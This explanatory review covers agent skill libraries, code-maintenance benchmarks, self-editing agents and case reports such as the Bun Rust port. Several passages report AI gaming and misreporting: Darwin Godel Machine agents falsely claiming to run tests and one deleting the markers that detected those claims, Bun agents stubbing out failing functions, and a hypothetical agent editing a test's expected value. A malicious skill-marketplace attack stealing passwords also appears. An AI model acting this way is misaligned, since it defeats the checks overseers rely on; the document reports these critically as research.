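An agent's skill library can grow without becoming more useful. *Selm* (2026) describes an agent for spreadsheet tasks that started with five skills and an accuracy of 17.5%. Adding five more skills didn't change its accuracy. In the next round, the system added two skills and lowered the ratings of four that had done badly, and accuracy rose to 30.0%. Because the system made both changes at once, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

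An imperfect checker will let some faulty skills into the library. Suppose half of an agent's new skills are sound, and the checker accepts every sound skill and rejects 80% of the faulty ones. Out of 1,000 new skills, the library keeps 500 sound and 100 faulty ones, so one stored skill in six is faulty. Testing each skill only when it arrives also misses skills that become faulty when a tool later changes. *Skill-V* (2026) therefore treats each skill as a claim with a version number, which the system tests against new experience and corrects when it fails.

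Sound skills can also do harm if the agent uses them for the wrong job. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found failures when agents retrieved the wrong skill, applied one in the wrong context or followed one too rigidly. If the right skill raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points and a wrong one lowers it by 10, loading skills helps on average only if the agent picks the right one more than a third of the time. Picking the right one is harder when a library contains, for example, ten similar skills for searching medical studies. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a review of 124 papers, found that retrieval from an unorganised list can get worse as the library grows.

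Merging similar skills makes it easier for an agent to choose the right one, but merging too many may make the skill document too long to help much. In SkillsBench, the few tasks with the longest skill documents gained only 0.7 points from them, compared with about 20 for tasks with short or medium ones. The tasks also differed, so length may not be the cause. Still, a short skill with a description of when it applies is easier for an agent to choose correctly and for a person to check.

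Removing unused skills is also risky. MUSE can drop skills that remain unused, which would clear out many duplicates, but a skill for preparing a yearly tax return might go unused for eleven months and still be correct. Retesting a skill is a better way to decide whether to keep it than counting its uses, especially for a tax skill, since the rules may have changed since the last return.

Libraries that accept skills from strangers need stricter checks. Jiang and colleagues describe an attack in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills entered a large marketplace and stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Such a skill could do its advertised job perfectly, so testing its results might not reveal the theft.

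## Experiments on keeping programs working as requirements change

A stored workflow or skill stays useful only while somebody maintains it. Maintenance covers repair, extension and self-revision, which researchers mostly test separately.

If the company behind the iron review's search tool renames a function, somebody has to repair the code before the clinic can get the same reviews again. In extension, the tool stays the same but the clinic wants more, such as a section on side effects and later a version for children. The original reviews must still work after each addition. In self-revision, the agent that maintains the review changes its own code. For example, if it often breaks `screen` while editing other steps, it might give itself a routine that tests `screen` before saving anything.

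### When a library changes

Most programs depend on libraries, ready-made code that other people maintain and change. GitChameleon 2.0, a benchmark from 2025, has 328 Python problems that each require code for a particular version of a library, and it checks the answers by running tests. The leading commercial models of the time solved about half. Public code contains many versions of the same function, so a model can easily write a call that was correct two years ago but no longer is.

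RustEvo², also from 2025, tested models on similar changes in the programming language Rust. Models solved 65.8% of the problems about functions that had recently become a stable part of a library. They solved only 38.0% of the problems about functions that had kept their names and inputs but behaved differently.

Both benchmarks require new code. FreshBrew, another 2025 benchmark, is closer to repair, because the agent has to move an existing Java project to a newer version of Java. The best model moved 52.3% of the projects. A move counts only if the project builds, passes its own tests and keeps most of its test coverage. The coverage condition prevents an agent from succeeding by deleting the tests that fail.

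These results are from older models, and current ones probably do much better. A renamed function is also one of the easier faults to repair, since the error message usually names the function.

### Replaying a project's history

Several benchmarks from 2026 test how well agents extend a program over many rounds. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 stretches of real development from 68 Python projects, with an average length of 233 days and 71 commits. The agents start with the code from the beginning of a stretch and try to make it pass the tests from the end.

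In each round, an "architect" agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a "programmer" agent changes the code to meet them. Software then runs the tests. Each new round starts with the code from the previous one, for up to 20 rounds in total.

The score for a round depends on n, the number of tests that pass. Let n₀ be the number that passed at the start and n* the number that pass in the project's real later version. If n is at least n₀, the score is a = (n − n₀)/(n* − n₀). If n is less than n₀, the score is a = (n − n₀)/n₀. Suppose 60 tests passed at the start and 100 pass in the later version. Code that passes 80 scores 0.5, and code that passes 45 scores −0.25.

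A measure called EvoScore then averages the round scores aᵢ as e = Σ γⁱaᵢ / Σ γⁱ, where γ above 1 gives later rounds more weight. An agent that scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 over three rounds has a plain average of 0.5, as does one that scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. With γ = 2, the first agent gets 0.46 and the second gets 0.63.

Chen and colleagues tested 20 models. Newer models always beat older ones from the same company, but most models met all the requirements in fewer than half of the tasks. Most models completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks without causing a regression, a change that breaks something that used to work. Only two versions of Claude Opus avoided regressions in more than half of the tasks.

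Gains were steepest in the first four rounds, probably because the models met the easy requirements first. Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models, but about ten would show such a trend by chance.

Part of the regression problem comes from the experiment's rules, which forbid both agents to run the tests. A programmer would normally run them before handing in a change, but here the architect learns of a regression only when it appears among the failures in the next round. SWE-CI does not cover repair after library changes, because Chen and colleagues chose only periods of a project's history in which its libraries stayed the same.

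### Agents that build on their own code

SWE-CI starts agents on code written by people, whereas *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has them write programs from scratch and then extend them. It has 36 problems, divided into 196 stages. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, searches based on the structure of the code, automatic fixes and three more languages. An agent that scatters Python-specific code through the first version has to rewrite much of it later.

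The agent starts each stage in a new conversation, with only the existing code and the new request. It never sees the hidden tests or its results on them. Under the strict standard, a stage counts as solved only if the program passes every test for that stage and all earlier stages.

GPT-5.5 did best, solving 14.8% of the stages, and no agent solved every stage of any problem. Across the models, the share of stages passing tests of basic, explicitly requested behaviour fell from 64.6% at the first stage to 35.5% at the last, while the average cost of a stage more than doubled. Under the strict standard, an agent that misreads a detail in the second stage fails every later stage too, unless it happens to correct the mistake without being told about it.

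Orlanski and colleagues also measured code quality in two ways. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in functions with more than ten independent paths through them. Each function's complexity is measured by its mass, C√L, where C is the number of independent paths and L is the number of lines.

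For example, a function with 20 paths and 100 lines has a mass of 200. Ten functions with three paths and 16 lines each have a combined mass of 120. A program made up of these 11 functions has an erosion of 200/320, or about 63%.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, while it rose over time in only 53% of 473 Python projects on GitHub. In one run, the main function of Claude Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The agents' programs had an average erosion of 0.68 and verbosity of 0.44, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for the GitHub projects.

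The experiment gives little evidence that messy code caused the agents' failures. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid common kinds of bloat, the erosion in its code fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages it solved also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Two other models also wrote cleaner code under these instructions without solving more stages. Bad structure may do more damage in projects longer than the three to eight stages tested.

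Newer models show a similar pattern. Snorkel AI, which supports the benchmark, lists a best strict score of 16.3% on its *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, achieved by GPT-6 Astra. In that run, Astra's verbosity was 0.16, lower than the human average, but it solved only slightly more stages than GPT-5.5.

### The same work with and without a history

Later stages may be harder than early ones, and SlopCodeBench can't separate that from the effect of the agent's earlier mistakes. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) could separate the two. It divided part of the history of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a group of related changes. Agents attempted the milestones in two ways, starting each one either from the project's real code or from the code they had produced in earlier milestones.

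Leading models scored over 80% when they started from the real code, but at most 38.0% when they had to build on their own earlier code. On scikit-learn, a machine learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. The tasks were the same, so most of the difference must come from the agents' earlier work.

The score is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either one is low. Recall is the share of the tests for new features that the agent makes pass. Precision is (f + 1)/(f + b + 1), where f is the number of tests the agent fixes and b is the number it breaks.

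Suppose a milestone has 20 tests for new features, and the agent fixes 15 but breaks 44 older tests. Its recall is 75% and its precision is 16/60, or 27%, so it scores 39%. But the average milestone has 6,218 older tests, so the agent would have broken only 0.7% of them. A program that scores near 38% can therefore still mostly work, though whether users could tolerate the broken parts would depend on what they were.

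The agents kept adding new features at a steady rate, but their precision stopped improving because old faults accumulated. They fully completed only a few milestones, most of them early in the sequence. Runs with many repeated edits and few tests did worst. This is a reason to have agents test more often, although weaker agents may be the ones that test less.

Scores are much higher on one-shot benchmarks. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists a top score of 97.0%, on problems that each start from human code. That is well above the 84% a model would get by solving only the problems that OpenAI's audit did not reject, so leaked answers may have helped. The comparison within SWE-Milestone is more informative because it uses the same tasks for both conditions.

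### Corrections and conflicting requests

In real projects, users usually say when something is wrong. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, included such feedback in FeatureLoop, a set of 61 tasks from 34 projects. As an agent works, it receives new or clarified requirements, similar to the revised instructions in Chat2Workflow, and also reports of requirements it has failed to meet.

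With both kinds of feedback, the best of 12 models completed 72.1% of the tasks. However, the models together fixed only 15.4% of failed stages within two corrections. Telling an agent that something is broken doesn't necessarily enable it to fix the problem, and some attempted repairs broke other parts of the program.

New requirements can also contradict old ones. The clinic might first accept only randomised trials and later ask for long-term side effects, which often appear only in other kinds of study. The agent then has to work out whether the old rule still applies to the rest of the review. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) tests such conflicts in 26 tasks of 5 to 15 rounds. Weaker agents typically missed early requirements, while stronger ones had trouble with conflicts, regressions and correcting their own mistakes in later rounds.

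### Agents that edit their own code

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely possible for real software. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, replaces the proof with a test. Its system keeps an archive of coding agents, much like the archive of workflows that Hu, Lu and Clune had used, and repeats four steps:

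1. **Choose.** Software picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. **Edit.** The parent examines records of failed tasks and changes a copy of its own code. It might add a better way to view files, for example.
3. **Test.** The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. **Keep or discard.** If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive. As in the earlier archive, agents with mediocre scores can stay.

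Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on a subset of SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which tests coding in several languages. The underlying language model stayed the same. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Newer models have since made larger gains without this kind of search. The 97.0% score on Vals AI's list used Mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple harness.

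The system also gamed a score. Some agents had claimed to run tests without doing so, so the researchers asked the system to reduce these false claims. One new agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' software used to detect the false claims.

Later systems changed how the search works. An agent that scores well can still be a poor parent if its edits tend to make things worse, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), estimates the value of an agent's whole line of descent. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) has agents share experience. The original system could not change its rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a 2026 system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

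These experiments test whether an agent can improve on a fixed set of tasks, not whether it can keep up with a changing world. Zhou and colleagues warn that progress can look more general than it is if researchers use related tasks to guide the edits, select agents and report the final score. They also point out that deeper changes to an agent affect more of its decisions and are harder to trace or undo. A bad edit to the agent that maintains the iron review could do more harm than a bad edit to the review itself, because it could damage every workflow the agent maintains.

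### Faults that no test reveals

The experiments differ in what the agent can learn about its mistakes:

| Experiment | What the agent learns during the work | Source of the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | Which tests fail after each round | The project's later version |
| Orlanski and colleagues | Only what it finds by itself | The researchers |
| Deng and colleagues | What it finds by running tests | The project's real history |
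| Feng and colleagues | Which stated requirements it has failed to meet | Checks prepared for each stage |
| *Darwin Godel Machine* | Records of failed tasks | Existing benchmarks |

In every row, somebody had worked out the correct behaviour beforehand, but a deployed workflow may have to handle changes that nobody has written tests for.

Suppose the clinic's nightly script collects each patient's level of ferritin, a protein that indicates how much iron the body has stored, and passes it to the iron review. One night the laboratory switches from micrograms per litre to picomoles per litre, so a patient whose result would have been 20 now has a result of about 45. The website still works, the field has the same name and the script still receives a number. But the review still uses micrograms, in which 20 suggests low iron and 45 looks normal, so it advises the patient as if she had enough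 iron.

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each piece of code an agent writes against the surrounding program before running it. The system rejects code that calls a missing tool, supplies inputs of the wrong type or returns the wrong type of result. In a test of web research, it rejected 8.6% of the pieces. This kind of check would catch a call to a renamed function, but it would not help with the ferritin value, because 20 and 45 are both valid numbers.

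Ordinary tests would probably miss the change too, since they often use saved data instead of the live website. The clinic could catch it with a control record, an invented patient whose ferritin level is always 20. If the script fetched 45 for that patient, it could stop and alert someone. But somebody has to think of the control record beforehand and decide which fields it should cover. The laboratory must also convert the invented patient's result the same way it converts real patients' results.

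An agent responsible for making the tests pass could defeat even a good test by changing the expected value from 20 to 45. The test would then pass while every patient's result remained wrong. It would be safer to let the agent propose changes to the script but require a person to approve any change to the control record.

### Months of unattended upkeep

None of these experiments left agents in charge of live programs for months. The 233 days in SWE-CI are recorded history, which the agents covered in at most 20 rounds. In SWE-Milestone, the average run through part of a project's history took 2 to 19 hours, depending on the agent and model. When a milestone needed different libraries, the specification included instructions for the change.

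*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) comes closer to testing whether an agent can extend a program unattended. It gives the agent 20 requests one after another, each in a new conversation, and continues even when the program has failed its hidden tests, so mistakes can build up as they might in a neglected project. But the agent only has to respond to requests, whereas an agent that maintains a live workflow also has to notice some problems without being asked.

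A long trial in live use would have to measure how long faults go undetected, how often a person has to step in and how often the agent damages something that was working. Researchers could plant faults in a copy of a live workflow that runs alongside the real one. They could, for example, convert the ferritin values to a different unit on a randomly chosen night and count the days until the agent detected the change.

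## Case reports of large jobs run by AI-written workflows

Programmers have given AI systems much larger jobs than the ones in these experiments, and some have published detailed accounts. In the largest of the four cases below, Claude wrote scripts that directed up to 64 agents at a time to rewrite a half-million-line program. A case report can show that a job of this size is possible, and it often includes details that benchmarks leave out, such as what the engineer did while the agents worked. But it has no comparison group, so it can't show how often such a job would succeed.

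### Scripts that start subagents

Anthropic introduced dynamic workflows in May 2026 as a feature of its coding assistant Claude Code. The user describes a job, and Claude writes a JavaScript program that divides it among subagents. Separate software, called the runtime, executes the program in the background. For the iron review, the script for finding and screening studies might look roughly like this:

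```
const found = await agent("Find studies on: " + args.question,
                          { schema: studyList })
const verdicts = await pipeline(found.studies, study =>
    agent("Is this study suitable? " + study))
return verdicts.filter(Boolean)
```

Here `agent` starts one subagent, `pipeline` starts one for each study, and `studyList` stands for a description of the first answer's required format. The script can't open files or run commands itself, but its subagents can. By default, at most 16 subagents work at once, and one run can start at most 1,000. As with programmatic tool calling, the results stay in the script's variables, and Claude receives only what the last line returns.

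That last line can hide a failure. If a subagent hits an error it can't recover from, its result is an empty value, which `filter(Boolean)` removes. If 3 of 20 subagents failed, the script would return 17 verdicts with no sign that any were missing. The sample script in Anthropic's documentation, a security audit, ends with the same filter. By contrast, when an error keeps the checking agents in Claude Code's built-in research workflow from verifying a claim, the report lists the claim as unverified.

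The user can save the script as a command, run it again with a new question, and edit it or ask Claude to edit it. If she restarts a stopped run, the runtime reuses finished results up to the first subagent that failed or whose instructions have changed, and reruns everything from that point on. The runtime blocks the script from reading the clock or drawing random numbers so that a restarted run makes the same calls, though the subagents' answers can still vary.

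### What the user approves

Before a run, the command-line version of Claude Code shows the user the planned phases and lets her start the run, read the script first or cancel. She can turn off this prompt for a saved or ready-made workflow in that project, but not for a script that Claude has just written. The desktop app shows the workflow's name, its phases and a warning about token use.

A list of phases gives the user little basis for approval. In the iron review, the list would be the same with or without the stale-question bug, so the user would have to open the script to find the bug.

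She may not see the prompt at all, depending on the permission mode:

| Permission mode | When the prompt appears |
| --- | --- |
| Manual, or accepting edits automatically | Before every run, unless she has turned it off for that workflow in that project |
| Auto | Before the first run only, and never when the "ultracode" setting is on |
| Bypass permissions | Never |
| Non-interactive use, or through the developer kit | Never, though permission rules can still block the run |

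With ultracode on, Claude plans a workflow for every substantial task without being asked. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* recommends using auto mode with dynamic workflows. In this mode, a classifier reviews actions on the user's behalf, and the user's first approval also covers scripts that Claude hasn't written yet. A user who wants to approve each stage of a job has to run each stage as a separate workflow, because a run pauses for the user only when a subagent needs permission.

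### The port of Bun

Bun is a toolkit for running and testing JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a programming language that leaves memory management to the programmer. Bun kept crashing or leaking memory because of mistakes that the compiler for Rust, another language, would mostly reject. Sumner expected a rewrite by hand to take a year, during which users would get no improvements (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). In May 2026 he tried the rewrite with about 50 dynamic workflows and a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had bought Bun five months earlier, so Sumner was testing his employer's model on software it owned.

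He chose to translate everything at once and to keep the program's structure as close to the original as possible. The work went through six stages:

1. **Rules.** Sumner talked with Claude for about three hours, and Claude turned the conversation into a guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust. A workflow then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Sumner read both documents.
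2. **Trial.** For each of three files, one agent wrote the Rust version, two reviewed it and a fourth applied their corrections.
3. **Translation.** The workflow did the same for all 1,448 Zig files. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, but none of the code worked yet.
4. **Compilation.** Sixty-four agents divided about 16,000 compiler errors among them.
5. **First runs.** Another workflow went through Bun's commands and fixed the crashes.
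6. **Tests.** Further workflows fixed failing tests, first on one machine and then on Linux, macOS and Windows. In two days, the number of failing test files on the shared test system fell from 972 to 23.

Each pair of reviewers saw the changed code but not the author's reasoning, and was told to assume the code was wrong. They caught real bugs this way, including code that compiled and looked plausible but would have freed the same memory twice.

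Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows and reading their output. When something went wrong, he usually had Claude change the workflow instead of fixing the code by hand. Two minutes into the full translation, agents started undoing one another's work with commands that affected the whole project, so he had the workflow forbid those commands. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, agents replaced some functions that had errors with empty ones. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

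The merged change added about a million lines. One person reading 500 lines an hour would need about 2,000 hours to read them once. Sumner read much of the code alongside the original, but he also judged the process by checking whether the reviewing agents caught differences between the two versions. This is similar to reviewing a script instead of the edits it makes, with a large test suite as an added safeguard.

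### The share of tests and the number of lines

Anthropic's announcement says that 99.8% of the existing tests passed. *Anthropic's Bun Rust rewrite merged at speed of AI* (Anderson, 2026) traces that figure to a post by Sumner five days before the merge, and the roundup *99% Bun-in-Rust, Codex Remote Control & the Rate-Limit Sleight of Hand* (2026) specifies that it covered only one version of Linux. Sumner reports that every test passed on all platforms by the merge on 14 May. He checked that the tests were running and says that nobody had skipped or deleted any.

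The line counts differ because they measure different things:

| Lines | What the figure counts |
| --- | --- |
| 535,496 | The original Zig code, without comments |
| About 750,000 | The Rust code in the port, according to Anthropic |
| 1,009,272 | All lines that the merged change added |
| About 780,000 | Bun's Rust code in July, after two more months of work |

The added lines can include comments, notes and files in other languages, which probably explains most of the gap between the second and third figures.

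The port cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices up to the merge, or about $114 for each Zig file. This excludes Sumner's own time and the work after the merge. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, but says nobody would have attempted it in practice.

### After the merge

By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one place, the Zig program did necessary work inside a check. Rust removes that kind of check from released versions, so the released program skipped that work, although test builds ran normally.

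Another fault was easier to see in the code. The old program could store about 8.4 million long file names, but an agent hard-coded a number that cut the limit to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. The agent noted in a comment that the number was temporary. Two AI reviewers still let it through, and the test suite of more than a million checks didn't reveal the lower limit.

People outside Anthropic have confirmed parts of this account. Sumner says that Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the version number of a then-unreleased Bun inside his own copy of Claude Code. Prisma, a software company whose hosting service runs on Bun, ran the same memory test on both versions. The old version's memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 rounds, while the new version's stayed near 118 MiB for 4,096 rounds.

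The Rust version has since become the standard release, Bun 1.4. Sumner counted 128 old bugs that it fixes. Bun's release notes also report lower memory use, but attribute part of the reduction to a change in how the program allocates memory.

Claude has also done some of the maintenance. Software continuously feeds unusual inputs to Bun's parsers and sends any fault it finds to Claude, which writes a test and a fix for people to review. This had produced about 15 proposed changes by July. It is a useful example of AI maintaining a live program, though a narrow one, because crashes are easy to detect automatically.

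### A C compiler from sixteen agents

Three months before the port, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. He describes the project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Carlini wrote the very simple workflow himself. Each agent ran in a loop that started a new session whenever the last one ended, and no script or lead agent assigned the work. An agent claimed a task by creating a file with the task's name, so that the others would choose something else.

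Carlini put most of his effort into tests and feedback. He wanted a nearly perfect checker because the agents would otherwise solve the wrong problem. With hundreds of separate tests, each agent could work on a different failure. But the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, is one huge program, so all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. His test software compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the new compiler had probably mishandled some of the selected files, and the software could narrow down which ones by compiling some of them with GCC instead. Each agent had a different selection, so the agents could work on different bugs.

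After two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, the agents had produced about 100,000 lines of Rust. The compiler could build Linux for three kinds of processor and passed 99% of most compiler test suites. However, Carlini lists serious defects:

- It calls GCC for one part of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, because its own output for that part was too large.
- Its assembler and linker, which do the last steps of producing a program, were unfinished and buggy, so the demonstration used GCC's.
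- It can't build every C project.
- Its output runs less efficiently than GCC's with all of GCC's optimisations turned off.
- Its source code is reasonable but well below what an expert would write.

Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limits but only partly succeeded, because new features and fixes often broke things that had worked. Deng and colleagues measured the same pattern when agents built on their own earlier code. Newer models might get further, but in this project the program became hard to extend within two weeks.

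The compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). According to Willison's summary, he was generally impressed. He also concluded that AI now automates implementation, which makes design more important, and that rewriting and translating programs is becoming a job for AI, a conclusion that fits Bun well.

### A healthcare platform

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes someone who, unlike Sumner and Carlini, is not an expert programmer. She runs a software platform for a healthcare practice that coding agents wrote for her. The platform handles scheduling and payroll and helps with clinical notes. The study draws on two interviews with her and six months of project records.

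She developed her workflow by trial and error. She described a feature and approved a plan. One agent then wrote the code, and another reviewed it without seeing the first agent's conversation. She tried the result in a private copy of the platform. No change went live without her approval, and the agents had no access to real patient data. At the end of a session, agents could propose lessons for a rulebook that agents would read in later sessions, and she decided which ones to keep.

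This worked well for things she could see, such as a page that behaved wrongly. It worked less well for backups and other background jobs, where she depended on automatic checks:

- Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running and nothing reported a failure.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result. If 50 checks should run and 45 do, all successfully, such a report shows 100%.
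- A monitor mistook long-running work for a failure and kept trying to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

The third fault is essentially the one that `filter(Boolean)` can cause. The fourth is the most worrying for self-maintaining workflows, because the automatic repair did more harm than no repair would have.

The operator learned to test her tests by recreating a fault and confirming that the check failed. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. Ferris and Bonilla also compared her checks with published security guidance and found that they covered 69 of 84 items. That is a good result for someone without training, but it shows only that the checks existed, as the backup monitors did, and not that they worked. The study doesn't measure how many faults the platform had or whether it was secure.

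### Research questions without an answer key

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a job that has no automatic checker. The agents had to investigate the central questions of two papers on AI, which were unpublished so that the agents couldn't look up the findings. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, internet access, $3,000 for model use and further credit for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

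They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help and proposed ideas close to the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and then presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished having spent less than half the model budget.

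The agents' instructions required them to have AI reviewers check their drafts. Over dozens of rounds, an agent's own review never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, so the workflow detected the failure but didn't repair it. In the port of Bun, a compiler error identified the file an agent had to fix, whereas an objection like "the evidence is too weak" may require designing a new experiment.

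The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Two papers are also a small sample. But the scores were low enough that bias alone probably doesn't explain them. A second run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's coding software, also had nearly all the same problems.

### How the four cases compare

| Case | Checker | What people did | Outcome | Upkeep |
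| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bun | An existing test suite that suited both versions | Chose the method, watched and corrected the workflows for 11 days | In general use | Shared between Claude and people |
| C compiler | Public test suites and GCC | Built the tests and the loop | Works on many projects, with known defects | Fixes often broke working features |
| Healthcare platform | Tests and monitors built along the way | Approved plans, lessons and releases | In use, with some checks that failed silently | Six months of records, with a person approving each release |
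| Research papers | AI reviewers, then the original authors | Set the question and the instructions | Rejected | None |

The cases with better checkers had better results, as the theory would predict. But four cases can't establish that the checkers were the cause, because the cases also differ in many other ways. Sumner's workflows, for example, cost over a hundred times what either Opus 4.8 research agent spent on model use. A larger budget might not have helped the research agents, though, since they left so much of theirs unspent.

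The clarity of the goal is harder to separate from the quality of the checker. Sumner had a complete program that already did what the new one should do, and Carlini had a standard language with a reference compiler. A clinic that wants a new workflow usually has nothing comparable, so the healthcare platform is probably a better guide to ordinary use than Bun, even though it is much less impressive as engineering.

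Expert supervision also varied. According to Anthropic's announcement, dynamic workflows handled the whole port, but by Sumner's account, he knew the code intimately and corrected the process repeatedly. Claude wrote the scripts, and Sumner supplied much of the judgement about what they should do. Without his corrections, the workflow might have delivered a program that compiled only because its difficult functions were empty, though the tests would have exposed many of them. Repeating the port with the same tests and budget but no supervision could measure his contribution.

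None of the four cases shows a workflow maintaining itself. The Bun workflows had no further use once they finished their job, so the later maintenance was on Bun, not the scripts. The healthcare platform comes closest to the long trial that the maintenance experiments lack, but its operator stayed in charge throughout.

### Which attempts get published

Case reports can all be accurate and still mislead readers about the odds of success, because teams that fail may not publish. If 100 teams try a port like Bun's, ten succeed, and only those ten write about it, readers will see ten successes and no failures.

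Bun could easily have ended up among the deleted projects. Anderson reports that, days before the merge, Sumner said there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out". If he had thrown it out, Anthropic would hardly have used it to introduce dynamic workflows. Anthropic also owns Bun, employs Sumner and Carlini, and sells the models they used, so it has a commercial interest in which projects people hear about.

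Both men disclose their connection to Anthropic and describe faults in detail, which makes their accounts of what happened more credible, but neither says how many similar projects failed. Carlini does report earlier attempts at the same compiler. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce one that worked, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project.

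AI-written research papers have the same problem. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many papers to conferences, announce the ones that get in and never mention the rest. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of getting at least one in. Sakana's report on its AI Scientist was more informative because it gave the number of submissions. Sakana submitted three papers to a workshop, and reviewers scored one of them above the threshold for acceptance.

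Researchers can also favour failures. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their choices, including which papers they selected and how they read the logs, could have shaped their results. The best protection against bias in either direction is to announce a project, its budget and its standard for success before it starts, then report the outcome whether or not it succeeds. A company that sells workflow software could do this for its next ten large migrations and report the hours its engineers spend supervising them.

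## Field data on AI output and human review

Researchers have used companies' detailed records of what their programmers and AI systems produce to measure how human review changes when output grows. These records cover far more work than case reports do, including work that nobody would write up as a success. But most of them describe changes to ordinary software rather than to workflows.

### What companies have deployed

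People still design most of the workflows that companies rely on. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams whose AI systems were in regular or pilot use, and analysed survey answers about 86 such systems. In 16 of the 20 interviews, developers had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. In one system that prepares requests for insurance approval, the model decides only how to do each step, and the steps always run in the same order: look up the patient's coverage, review whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identify risks.

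Fourteen of the 20 teams used models without any further training. Teams said training takes a lot of work and they would have to repeat it whenever they changed to a newer model. Only 9% of the surveyed systems used a prompt optimiser such as DSPy, while people wrote the prompts for 79%, sometimes with a model's help.

People also check these systems often. In the survey, 68% of systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. Of the 31 respondents who described how they evaluated outputs, 74% relied on people and 52% used an AI judge, often both. In two of the interview cases, an AI judge sends low-confidence answers to experts, who also check a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

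Pan and colleagues found many participants through their own professional networks, and they warn against reading the percentages as fixed rates for the whole industry. They finished collecting data in November 2025, six months before Anthropic introduced dynamic workflows. Zhong and colleagues wrote in 2026 that developers still build such workflows almost entirely by hand, but they based their account of industry practice partly on Pan and colleagues' interviews.

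### More code and longer waits

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can read and comment on before somebody merges it into the main version of the program. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University studied pull requests and other work at more than 700 software companies between 2021 and March 2026. Their data came from Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, and covered over 700,000 employees.

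According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, Chen and Stratton used a difference-in-differences design, which takes the change at companies that have just adopted coding agents and subtracts the change over the same period at companies whose situation stayed the same. After adoption, companies produced 30% more lines of code, 20% more commits and 23% more pull requests. The rate at which they completed Issues and Epics, the entries for tasks and larger features in planning software, did not change significantly. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* adds that those tasks did not become larger or more complex.

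The average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Reviewers left 35% more comments per pull request, and the share on which they demanded changes nearly doubled.

These figures also imply a larger backlog. By Little's law, the average number of open pull requests equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one stays open. With 23% more arriving and each staying open 49% longer, companies would have about 1.23 × 1.49 = 1.83 times as many open at once.

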